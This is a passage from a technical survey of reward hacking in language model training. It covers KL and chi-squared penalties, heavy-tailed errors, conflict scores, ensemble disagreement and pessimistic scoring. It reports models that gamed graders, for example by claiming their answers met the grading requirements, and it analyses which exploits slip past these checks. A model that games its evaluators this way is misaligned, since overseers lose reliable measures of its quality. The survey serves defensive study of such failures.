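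A larger reward model supplied the gold scores, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Dai and colleagues collected the answers a model gave during PPO training and paired each with the starting model's answer to the same prompt. They checked whether the smaller reward model and the gold model scored the same answer higher. Over three runs, the two agreed in 72% to 76% of comparisons involving supported answers, but only 58% to 62% of those involving unsupported ones. Guessing would match the gold model 50% of the time.

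That supports the premise, although unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap. Unsupported answers became more common as training went on, and training had selected those later answers for high scores. Such selection would lower the reward model's accuracy even on familiar text. Length could also contribute, because plain PPO pushed answers close to the maximum length. If one token in 1,000 lacks support regardless of the answer's content, 18% of 200-token answers and 39% of 500-token answers will count as unsupported.

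Support does not make a score reliable either. Averaged over the three runs, the reward model misjudged 26% of the comparisons with supported answers and 40% of those with unsupported ones. At those rates, most of its mistakes involve supported answers unless more than about 39% of the comparisons are with unsupported ones.

Dai and colleagues used the same measure to change the training. PPO uses a second network to estimate the final score of a partly written answer. Their version assigns the lowest possible value to tokens without support and is meant to leave the estimates for other tokens unchanged. The gold score kept rising with all three sizes of reward model, whereas with most other methods it eventually fell. In a separate test with GPT-4o as judge, their model beat the starting model in 62% of comparisons after 158 training steps, while a model trained by ordinary PPO won 47%.

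The method also worked at KL distances where models trained with a KL penalty had already begun to get worse. A model can evidently move far from the reference model and still write the kinds of text the reward model was trained on.

Dai and colleagues prove that their idealised method improves steadily until it reaches the best model that uses only supported tokens, where "best" means having the highest proxy score. If the reward model overrates a familiar kind of answer, the method will favour that kind too. They acknowledge that a reward model that learned the wrong preferences is a separate problem.

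Even when a check for unfamiliar answers catches an exploit, it may do so for an incidental reason. In a case study from *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a reward model placed a wordy answer with several steps of mathematical reasoning at the 99.8th percentile, although the answer was wrong. A second score flagged the answer as unlike the training data, probably because the answer ignored the required format. That score might not have flagged an equally wordy wrong answer in the right format.

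### Large errors have to be rare

One mathematical reason to expect the worst exploits to be rare is that an evaluator is only worth using if its scores correlate with what it is meant to measure. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call a score a proxy only if it correlates positively with the target over the reference model's behaviour. By their definition, reward hacking happens when a model optimised for the proxy does worse on the target than the reference model.

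Put the proxy and the target on standard scales, so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the reference model's answers, and let $\rho$ be their correlation. The proxy score then splits into two parts:

$$Z_{\text{proxy}} = \rho\, Z_{\text{target}} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error, the part of the score that is uncorrelated with the target. It too has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the reference answers, so it can be very large only on answers that the reference model rarely gives. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and target, the error can add one standard deviation or more to the proxy score of at most 16% of reference answers, three or more for at most 2%, and ten or more for at most 0.2%. A good evaluator can therefore make mild mistakes on quite a large share of reference answers, though its worst mistakes must be rare.

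Optimisation changes how often the model gives each answer, so the average of $\varepsilon$ can drift away from zero. The chi-squared divergence limits how far:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - 1.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of $\varepsilon$ under the new model is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Putting this into the first equation and rearranging gives the bound that Laidlaw and colleagues prove:

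$$\Delta_{\text{target}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Each $\Delta$ is the change in an average, measured in standard deviations over the reference answers. If the gain in proxy score exceeds the penalty for divergence, the target must have improved. The general theorem covers systems that act over many steps and is stated in terms of how often they reach each situation. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, this is how often it gives each answer.

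The four invented answers from earlier illustrate the bound. When the reference model gives the short answer 90% of the time and the invented citation 0.1%, the correlation between proxy and target is 0.56. The optimal model at $\beta = 0.5$ has a chi-squared divergence of 1.58. The bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.13 points on the target, and the actual gain is 0.19.

If the four answers keep the same scores but the reference model gives them equally often, the correlation is −0.6. The evaluator then no longer qualifies as a proxy, so the bound does not apply, and the fall in the target from 6.5 to 4.9 does not count as reward hacking on this definition.

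Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence because it increases far more when rare answers become common. If an answer's probability rises from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is about 0.08, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100.

In all five environments tested, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, but optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered the true reward. The failures usually involved behaviour that was very unlikely before optimisation. In the traffic simulation, for example, cars stopped for good on a slip road, which human drivers hardly ever do.

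These results support the claim that the original model rarely gives exploits, but the choice of cases favours that conclusion. Three of the environments come from Pan and colleagues' study of known failures. The definition also counts only failures that leave a model worse than it started, so if a reference model already pads its answers, that existing padding is part of the baseline and doesn't count as an exploit.

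In the language model experiment, a larger reward model again supplied the true reward. The starting model scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94. This difference of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation between runs with the KL penalty, which was 0.27. Laidlaw and colleagues also report each penalty at the strength that gave the best true reward, and a developer without access to that reward could not choose the strength this way.

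### Rare errors that a KL penalty misses

The cheapness of rare answers under a KL penalty has an extreme consequence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy score as the sum of true quality $V$ and an error $X$. They ask what happens if $X$ has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

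If the proxy score has a heavy tail under the reference model, there are models with an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from it. One can construct such a model by choosing a high threshold $t$ and giving answers that score above $t$ a total probability of $1/t$. Since each of these answers scores more than $t$, together they raise the average by roughly 1 point or more.

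Suppose the original model's chance of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. With $t = 1{,}000$, the new model gives answers scoring above $t$ one time in 1,000, and its KL divergence from the original model is about 0.013. With $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it gives them one time in 1,000,000, and the divergence is below 0.00003. If the chance of a score above $t$ were $e^{-t}$ instead, which is not a heavy tail, the divergence would be about 0.99 at $t = 1{,}000$ and would not approach zero as $t$ increased.

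In this outcome, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic, the model's answers are on average no better than before, though not necessarily worse. Nearly all of them are the reference model's usual answers, and the score rises because of a few that the evaluator vastly overrates. Training does not necessarily lead to this outcome, since many other models also achieve high penalised scores. Capping the score prevents the problem, so heavy tails cannot explain exploits of a test that scores only 0 or 1.

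If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises average quality without limit. The optimal model multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(V/\beta) \times \exp(X/\beta)$. Because the error $X$ is independent of the quality $V$, the factor $\exp(X/\beta)$ favours answers with higher error without lowering average quality.

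To test which case applies to real reward models, Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores were roughly normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed. Results for strings of random tokens were ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring strings also found no extreme scores, but it could cover only a tiny fraction of the possible texts.

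The best string from that search had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A model that gave this string 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and an average score less than 0.03 higher. That is a large divergence for a small gain, but the calculation covers only one exact text. If many strings share the same flaw, the calculation should use their combined probability. Raising the probability of a kind of answer from one in 10,000 to 1% requires a KL divergence of only about 0.04.

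Light tails alone are not enough, because real errors are probably not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe an imaginary evaluator that scores very good and very bad answers exactly but scores middling ones with a lot of noise. Middling here means within one standard deviation of average quality, which covers about 68% of answers. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores still go to middling answers, so selecting for ever higher scores cannot push average quality beyond the top of the middling range.

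Kwa and colleagues also use dependence between error and quality to explain the fall in gold scores that Gao and colleagues found. Features that earn undeserved points may themselves make answers worse, and this could happen even if the features are common.

### Comparing the score with the probability

If exploits are rare answers with high scores, one could look for answers whose score and probability disagree. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Misalignment*, do this with a conflict score:

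$$C(x,y) = \left|\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|.$$

The reference model generates several answers to each prompt, eight in the main experiments. The means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ are calculated from these answers, so each answer is compared only with others to the same prompt. An answer whose score is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and whose log-probability is 1 standard deviation below the mean gets a conflict score of 2.5.

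An answer 1.5 below average in score and 1 above average in log-probability also gets 2.5, because the formula takes the absolute difference. Liu and colleagues want both kinds. They argue that a conflict arises either because one model knows something the other doesn't, or because at least one of them is ignorant. Their examples come from a safety task in which the reference model and the reward model had each seen only some categories of harm:

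| Subject of the prompt | Log-probability | Proxy score | What the answer is like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding one's own violence from the police | −462.00 | 3.48 | Harmless, and the reward model rightly favours it |
| Secretly dumping toxic chemicals | −412.30 | 3.91 | Harmful, and the reward model wrongly favours it |
| Manipulating victims of trafficking | −261.50 | −1.95 | Harmful, and the reward model rightly penalises it |
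| Tricking people into military service | −288.25 | −3.69 | Harmless, and the reward model wrongly penalises it |

Only the answer about chemicals is an exploit, assuming the reward model would score a safer reply to the same prompt lower. The reward model makes the opposite mistake with the answer about military service, scoring a good answer too low and so steering the model away from it. In the other two cases, the reward model corrects the reference model, as it is supposed to.

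The harmless answer about violence has a lower log-probability than the exploit. The two answer different prompts, so their raw log-probabilities are not strictly comparable, and the difference may be due to length. The harmless answer has about 90 words and the harmful one about 80, so both average roughly −5.1 per word. Their proxy scores are also close, so these two measures don't distinguish the harmless correction from the exploit. Liu and colleagues concede that such cases are hard to tell apart, and their solution is to send all high-conflict cases for review.

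The algorithm selects whole prompts rather than individual suspicious answers. It first finds prompts for which ranking the sampled answers by proxy score agrees poorly with ranking them by probability. It keeps those whose average conflict score exceeds a threshold and sends all their sampled answers to a better judge. Liu and colleagues retrained the reward model on the resulting labels and used it to train the reference model with PPO. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen answers.

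The reference model had 6.9 billion parameters and the reward model 1 billion. On the safety task they had trained on different sets of harm categories, with one in common. On the helpfulness task, each had trained on its own 30% of a public dataset. These are the gold scores after training when a stronger reward model supplied the labels:

| Task | Conflict threshold | Random answers | High-conflict answers |
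|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (lower is safer) | 1.4 | 2.27 | 1.59 |
| Safety | 1.5 | 2.29 | 1.60 |
| Safety | 1.6 | −0.64 | −2.90 |
| Helpfulness (higher is better) | 1.0 | 0.22 | 2.33 |
| Helpfulness | 1.2 | 0.51 | 2.31 |
| Helpfulness | 1.5 | 1.03 | 3.36 |

Without any extra labels, PPO scored 3.92 on safety and −2.32 on helpfulness. Labeling high-conflict answers worked better than labeling random ones at every threshold. The stronger reward model supplied the labels and measured the results, which could inflate the method's measured gains, but labels from GPT-4o gave similar gains.

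Liu and colleagues also emphasise that higher thresholds gave better results from fewer labels. This is hard to interpret because, on the safety task, the control of randomly chosen answers also did far better at the threshold of 1.6, where there were supposedly fewer of them. Something other than the choice of high-conflict answers must have contributed to that improvement.

The experiments show that high-conflict prompts are a good use of a labelling budget, but not what share of the flagged answers were exploits. Labels would also help the reward model if most of those answers were good ones it had underrated.

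### How many rare answers are exploits

Even when exploits are much more common among rare answers, most rare answers may not be exploits. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 sampled answers are exploits, and that 8 of these are among the 100 rarest. The exploit rate is then 8% among the rarest 100 and about 0.2% among the other 900. Rarity would help a reviewer, who could find 80% of the exploits by checking a tenth of the answers. But a rule that blocked or penalised all of the rarest 100 would be wrong about 92 of them.

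Exploits are easier to find by looking for answers that have high proxy scores as well as being rare. Suppose all 10 exploits are among the 100 highest-scoring answers, and that score and rarity are unrelated among the non-exploits. About 8 of the 92 rare non-exploits would then have high scores too, and roughly half of the rare, high-scoring answers would be exploits.

Excellent answers are often rare too. If a reference model usually makes a mistake in a proof, the correct version will be rare, and a good reward model will score it highly. Optimisation is meant to make such answers more common. The more often excellent answers are both rare and high-scoring, the less one can infer from those two properties that an answer is an exploit.

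### Exploits that ordinary answers already contain

Rarity does not help identify an exploit that is common in the reference model's answers. If 300 of the 1,000 answers contain padding that the reward model overrates, the 100 rarest answers can include at most a third of the padded ones. Padding and flattery are familiar examples, and *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that reward hacking mostly relies on surface features of meaningful text, such as length.

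Reward models learn some mistakes from the comparisons they are trained on. If labellers tend to choose longer answers, or answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to favour such answers too, and more comparisons of the same kind make it learn the bias more reliably. The rarity argument doesn't cover these mistakes, because it is about mistakes caused by too little evidence.

The conflict score is also weakest for exploits that the original model often gives. A flattering answer with a high probability and a high score produces little conflict, and Liu and colleagues treat such agreement as low-risk because they assume a strong reference model. The KL penalty has the same weakness, since it limits how far training can increase a common fault but does not reduce the fault below its original level.

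Whether a given exploit is rare also depends on how developers prepared the reference model. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compares two models as starting points for training on science questions, where a language model grades answers against a list of requirements. The first had learned to imitate answers that a teacher model wrote to satisfy the requirements. The second had learned from a teacher model's feedback on its own answers, a method called on-policy distillation.

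A keyword search of the models' answers after 600 steps of reinforcement learning flagged 75.2% of the first model's and 1.7% of the second's for language such as claims to be correct or to meet the requirements. The same judge then regraded the flagged answers with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone. The first model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's from 0.894 to 0.889. The first model had probably learned to make these claims from the answers it imitated. If so, the exploit was part of its ordinary behaviour before optimisation began.

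## Whether evaluator uncertainty marks exploits

Reference probability depends only on the model that writes the answers. An alternative is to estimate how reliable each of the evaluator's scores is. If the scores for exploits tend to be more uncertain, this estimate could flag exploits without new human judgements, even when the reference model often produces them. Whether this works depends on why the scores are wrong.

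### Why a score can be unreliable

An evaluator may have too little data on a kind of answer, or people may disagree about that kind of answer however much data there is. The data may also be plentiful and consistent but wrong, which leads to a confident error.

Suppose labellers compare two kinds of answer, A and B, and several reward models each learn from a random resample of the comparisons. If a share $p$ of the labellers choose A, the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a lead of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ points. With $n$ comparisons, the models' leads have a standard deviation of roughly $1/\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}$.

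| Situation | Comparisons | Labellers choosing A | A's lead in points | Spread between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | 10 | 70% | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Divided labellers | 1,000 | 70% | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Confident error | 1,000 | 90% | 2.20 | 0.11 |

With ten comparisons, the spread is almost as large as the lead, so some models may well score B higher. With more comparisons, the spread shrinks because the models all learn the same modest lead, even though the labellers are still divided. The small size of the lead reflects that division, but the spread does not.

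In the last row, suppose that A is the worse answer and labellers choose it because it sounds more confident. The models then all score the worse answer 2.2 points higher, give or take about a tenth of a point.

The spread between reward models' scores is therefore mainly a measure of missing data. But it can be small even where data is missing, because reward models built from the same language model may extrapolate to unfamiliar answers in the same way.

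### Ensemble disagreement and the pessimistic score

An ensemble is a group of evaluators that score the same answers. Ensemble disagreement is the standard deviation of their scores:

$$U(x,y) = \operatorname{std}\big(r_1(x,y), \ldots, r_K(x,y)\big).$$

With two evaluators, the standard deviation of their scores is proportional to the gap between them. The scores must first be on a common scale, because two reward models that rank all answers identically could still score every answer 5 points apart, which would look like strong disagreement. Rescaling each model's scores to the same mean and standard deviation over a whole dataset removes a constant difference, but not differences that vary from prompt to prompt.

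The pessimistic score subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from the score:

$$r_{\text{pess}}(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - \lambda\, U(x,y).$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average of the evaluators' scores and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. An answer now does best if all the evaluators score it highly. The following invented example uses three evaluators, with $\lambda = 1$ and the target measured from 0 to 10:

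| Answer | A | B | C | Mean | Disagreement | Pessimistic score | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.08 | 1.92 | 7 |
| Unusual and excellent | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.82 | 2.18 | 9 |
| Long, with gibberish in the middle | 8.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.83 | 1.17 | 1 |
| Confident, with an invented citation | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.08 | 3.42 | 2 |

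Evaluator A overrates the gibberish so much that the gibberish also has the highest mean. Under the pessimistic score, it ranks last, and the answer with the invented citation ranks first because all three evaluators overrate that answer by a similar amount.

A larger penalty makes the ranking worse. At $\lambda = 2$, the invented citation still scores 3.34, while the excellent answer falls to 1.37, below the plain one at 1.84. Ranking the answers by their lowest score from any evaluator also puts the invented citation first, with 3.4.

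### A direct test of disagreement against quality

Bukharin and colleagues tested whether disagreement between reward models predicts an answer's quality, as scored by an artificial gold model. They trained two reward models on the same comparisons, labelled by the gold model, and changed only the random seed that sets the order of the training data. They then measured how the two models' disagreement about an answer correlated with its gold score.

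The correlation between uncertainty and quality was −0.05 on ordinary answers from the reference model, so uncertainty was almost useless as a guide there. It was −0.70 on adversarial answers, which another model had learned to write to fool one of the two reward models. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that high uncertainty is a useful warning, but that differences among low values mean little. They therefore advise against simply penalising uncertainty throughout training, because the penalty may add noise.

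The correlation of −0.70 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search for adversarial answers produced part of it. The search rewarded answers for a high value of $r_1 - \lambda r_2$, with $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, as long as $r_1$ stayed above the reference average. This strongly favored answers with a low $r_2$, the second reward model's score. Since that model was trained on the gold model's labels, answers it scores low will usually have low gold scores too.

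A simplified case shows how strong this effect can be. If every adversarial answer scores exactly 2 with the first reward model and less than 2 with the second, disagreement is proportional to $2 - r_2$. Its correlation with the gold score is then the negative of the correlation between $r_2$ and the gold score. A correlation of −0.70 would mean only that the second model's scores correlate at 0.70 with the gold scores on these answers. Ordinary answers have no built-in link, because either reward model may give the higher score.

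The paper also uses the same symbol for disagreement and for the search objective $r_1 - \lambda r_2$, so it is unclear which one the correlations describe. The objective is mostly a large negative multiple of $r_2$, so its correlation with the gold score would depend even more directly on the second model's accuracy. The −0.05 correlation is probably for plain disagreement, because if it were for the objective, the second model's scores would have to be nearly unrelated to the gold scores on ordinary answers.

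The experiment shows that a second reward model can give low scores to bad answers that the first overrates, even if the two models differ only in the order of their training data. It cannot show how many bad answers both models overrate, because the search steered away from those. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss answers that every reward model overrates.

High disagreement alone seems to be a poor sign of an exploit. With the full method, 93% of the adversarial answers to the training prompts passed the strict test, which requires an above-average proxy score and a very low gold score. When the search gave both reward models equal weight, and so looked only for a large gap between them, 16% passed. This version may also have lacked the method's final filtering step, which would account for some of the drop. The rate may also be low because two reward models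 can both rate a good answer highly but differ on how highly.

### What early ensemble experiments found

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) compared three ways of optimising against several reward models: averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, and penalising disagreement. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reviews this and other early work, and reports that the cautious ways of combining scores could reduce overoptimisation substantially, particularly when the comparison data contained wrong labels.

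Eisenstein and colleagues, in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), found that reward models which perform similarly on their training distribution can score the same answer very differently once optimisation has changed what the language model writes. Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members came from separately pretrained language models than when they shared one pretrained model and differed only in later training. But even the more varied ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because all their members made some of the same mistakes.

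Disagreement was less useful in an earlier study. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), Gleave and Irving used disagreement among an ensemble of reward models to choose which comparisons people should label next. This worked no better than choosing at random, and the estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the models' actual errors. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to the models being similar, since they all came from the same language model.

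### What averaging removes and what it leaves

Afrin and Shihab offer a mathematical explanation for both the benefits and the limits of ensembles. In the simplest version, evaluator $j$ makes an error $e_j = c + u_j$ on each answer, where all the evaluators share $c$ and $u_j$ is specific to one of them. These parts are independent and average zero over the answers. For $J$ evaluators,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[U^2] = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u).$$

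The first formula gives the variance of the error in the average score, and the second gives the average squared disagreement. The shared error $c$ appears only in the first. Suppose both parts have a variance of 1 and there are four evaluators. The average score then has an error variance of 1.25, and the average squared disagreement is 0.75. Without the shared error, the error variance would fall to 0.25, but the disagreement would stay at 0.75.

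The difference matters more when the scores are used to select answers. If the errors are normally distributed, the score of the best-of-n winner exceeds its true quality by at most $\sqrt{2\operatorname{Var}(\bar e)\log n}$ on average. For $n = 32$, this limit is 2.9 points with the shared error and 1.3 without it. The disagreement alone does not show which limit applies.

No other calculation from the scores alone can reveal the shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that raising an answer's supposed quality by any amount $h$ and lowering every evaluator's supposed error on it by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged. In the invented example, scores of 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6 are equally consistent with a good answer that the evaluators scored correctly and a bad one that they all overrated. Telling these apart requires outside evidence, such as a check that the citation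 exists, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It proves that, under what it calls mild assumptions, optimising against the average of $n$ reward models approaches the ideal result at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of reward models would roughly halve the shortfall. But this can happen only if the models' errors cancel out, and averaging more models does not remove an error that favours the same bad answers in all of them.

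How much real evaluators share can be expressed as an effective number of independent evaluators. If every error has the same variance and the average correlation between them is $\rho$, this number is

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}.$$

In Afrin and Shihab's experiments, four reward models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. This implies a correlation of about 0.56 between the models. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones. Afrin and Shihab also cite *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine leading language models from seven families were equivalent to about two independent judges.

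The figure of 1.5 may be too low, because Afrin and Shihab measured the errors against another reward model, and any error in that model's score looks like an error shared by all four reward models. They show that using two reference scores with independent errors would correct for this, but they confirmed the correction only in simulations. On open-ended prompts, the scores from two candidate reference models had a rank correlation of −0.21, so at least one of them must have been a poor measure of quality there.

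In a separate experiment, Afrin and Shihab compared rules for combining scores. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 320 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions with known solutions. Five reward models scored the answers, and the researchers kept 120 problems for the final test.

Selecting answers by their average score across all five reward models gave a correct answer 10% of the time. This was 2.8 percentage points better than selecting by a single reward model did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the other five selection rules, including one that penalised disagreement between the models, did detectably better than the plain average. The largest advantage was 0.8 percentage points, or one problem in 120.

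The experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the penalty. Only 3% of the small model's answers were correct, and for 59% of the problems all 32 answers were wrong, so no rule could have helped on those problems.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers in best-of-n

A pessimistic score can also use an uncertainty estimate that needs only one reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* trains a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using typical answers that the reference model wrote to GSM8K problems. The network's error tends to be larger on answers unlike these, so the error serves as the uncertainty estimate.

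The paper tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with up to 512 answers per problem. Besides GSM8K, it used the harder mathematics problems of MATH-500 and the mixed reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard, without retraining the network. The table gives the percentage of problems for which each rule selected a correct answer:

| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
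| Reward model alone, at its best $n$ | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Reward model alone, $n = 512$ | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty, $n = 512$ | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone, $n = 512$ | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and more than half of it on the other two. But it measures how unusual an answer is rather than whether evaluators disagree about it, so it is at least as close to reference probability as to ensemble disagreement. On the two harder sets, the best rule at $n = 512$ ignored the reward model's score and chose the most typical answer. The score was evidently so unreliable there that using it at all made the selection worse.

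Some of the gain may come from formatting, because the penalty also filters out answers that give the right result in the wrong format. If the grading depended on format, the method would look better at avoiding exploits than it is.

The size of the network's error also doesn't directly measure how wrong a score is likely to be. A larger network reproduced the representations about twice as accurately, yet accuracy at $n = 512$ fell from 82.2% to 80.2%. The paper's explanation is that the larger network also learned to reproduce unfamiliar answers well, so it was worse at detecting them.

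The paper also proves that the method improves on ordinary best-of-n in a simplified mathematical setting. The proof assumes that the reward model makes mistakes only on unfamiliar features, so it doesn't cover a reward model that has learned to overrate something common, such as length.

### Whether conservative training can backfire

The methods so far apply caution while optimising a model or selecting its answers. Developers can also apply caution earlier, by keeping a model close to its reference version before optimising it against a reward model. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can make later reward hacking worse.

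They first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on existing comparisons with direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model without a separate reward model. They made three versions, each with a different strength of penalty for diverging from the reference model. They then optimised each version for the average score of three smaller reward models on GSM8K problems, and used the share of correct answers as the true reward.

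To measure hacking, Sahoo and colleagues divided the proxy and true rewards by the size of their respective starting values and subtracted the scaled true reward from the scaled proxy reward. They added up the positive differences over the course of training.

| Penalty in the first stage | Accumulated positive gap | Average disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
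| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The gap grew with the penalty, but the evidence for a general effect is weak. The gap was negative for most of training, falling as low as −3 million in the least conservative run, and the totals leave out all of these negative values. The second-stage penalty also increased with the first-stage penalty, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

Sahoo and colleagues report no repeated runs. They claim statistical significance at the 5% level because the three results are in perfect order, but three values fall into a given order by chance one time in six.

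Their explanation is that conservative training makes a model's answers less varied, and that optimisation then quickly finds the reward models' weaknesses. But the measured variety was nearly the same in all three versions, and the proof in the paper's appendix implies that a stronger penalty makes answers more varied.

The reward models disagreed more about the most conservative model's answers than about the least conservative model's, even though the most conservative model's answers were closer to their training data. If repeated runs show the same pattern, answers close to the training data do not always get reliable scores, and it is worth measuring closeness and disagreement separately.

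### Combining reference probability with uncertainty

Taking uncertainty to mean ensemble disagreement, one can sort exploits by how often the reference model gives them and by whether the evaluators agree about them:

| | Low uncertainty: evaluators agree | High uncertainty: evaluators disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Common in the reference model's answers** | Widespread faults that all the evaluators reward, such as padding or flattery | Ordinary answers that one evaluator misjudges, such as answers in a language missing from its training data |
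| **Rare in the reference model's answers** | Unusual faults that no evaluator checks for, such as an invented citation to a medical journal | Strange texts that fool one evaluator, such as gibberish inside a long answer |

Most preventive methods assume that exploits are rare and have high uncertainty. A KL penalty discourages a model from producing such exploits, and a pessimistic score lowers their reward. Bukharin and colleagues searched for answers that the reward models scored very differently, so the adversarial answers they found mostly fit this description. Excellent answers can also be rare and have high uncertainty, so a strong penalty suppresses some of them too.

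A pessimistic score gives almost no protection against a rare exploit when the evaluators agree on its score. A KL penalty still limits the exploit, but less so the more it outscores other answers. The conflict score, which compares an answer's proxy score with its reference probability, could flag the exploit, but it would also flag rare answers that deserve their high scores.

Common exploits with high uncertainty are easy to collect because the reference model already writes them. A reviewer can sample ordinary answers and check those on which the evaluators differ most. The correlation of −0.05 on ordinary answers suggests that this would often be a poor use of the reviewer's time. But that figure comes from two nearly identical reward models, and evaluators trained on different data might disagree in more informative ways.

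Neither a KL penalty nor a pessimistic score helps with exploits that are common in the reference model's outputs and that all the evaluators reward. The KL penalty is small because the behaviour is common, and the pessimistic score stays high because the evaluators agree. Finding these exploits requires a measurement of the target that does not share the evaluators' mistakes.

An exploit can also move from one group to another. If the current evaluators all accept an invented citation, adding one that looks up sources would create disagreement. Training a reference model on answers that contain a rare exploit can make that exploit common. This probably happened with the models in *OPD Before RL* that claimed to have met the grader's requirements.

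## Which exploits optimisation reaches

A flaw in an evaluator does damage only if optimisation finds answers that benefit from it. A reward model might assign its highest score to some string of random characters, but this hardly matters if the model under training never produces that string. An exploit is reachable for a method that is likely to find it within its budget of samples or training steps, so an exploit that is reachable for one method may not be for another.

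### One exploit under two methods

Suppose an exploit pattern has a total reference probability of 0.0001, so the reference model produces it about once in 10,000 answers. The evaluator scores it 3 points above all other answers, which score equally. At the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the pattern's share of the answers is

$$s = \frac{0.0001\, e^{3/\beta}}{0.0001\, e^{3/\beta} + 0.9999}.$$

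With $\beta = 1$, the factor $e^{3}$ is about 20.1, and the share is $0.00201/(0.00201 + 0.9999)$, or 0.2%. With $\beta = 0.3$, the factor $e^{10}$ is about 22,026, and the share is $2.2026/(2.2026 + 0.9999)$, or 69%. Most of the change happens between $\beta = 0.5$, where the share is 3.9%, and $\beta = 0.2$, where it is 99.7%.

Best-of-n returns the exploit whenever at least one of the $n$ draws contains it, which happens with probability

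$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n.$$

For $n = 100$ this is $1 - 0.9999^{100}$, about 1%. For $n = 10{,}000$ it is about 63%.

The size of the exploit's score lead matters a great deal under the KL penalty but not under best-of-n, where any lead is enough to win. If the lead were 1.5 points instead of 3, the exploit's share at $\beta = 0.3$ would fall from 69% to 1.5%, but best-of-n would return it just as often. Rarity matters more under best-of-n. An exploit 100 times rarer would need 100 times as many draws, whereas under the KL penalty at $\beta = 0.3$ an extra 1.4 points of score would make up for it.

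If the evaluator had 100 separate flaws, and each had its own exploit that appeared in a sampled answer with probability 0.0001, best-of-100 would return one of the exploits about 63% of the time.

### How training moves probability

Actual training doesn't jump to the optimum. It moves there gradually, and along the way some scoring errors matter much more than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse this for policy gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes PPO. Their mathematical model has one prompt, a finite set of answers, and exact updates instead of estimates from samples. In the simplest case, where the answers have no features in common, the model's internal weight $\theta_y$ for answer $y$ changes at the rate

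$$\frac{d\theta_y}{dt} = \pi_t(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r_t\big).$$

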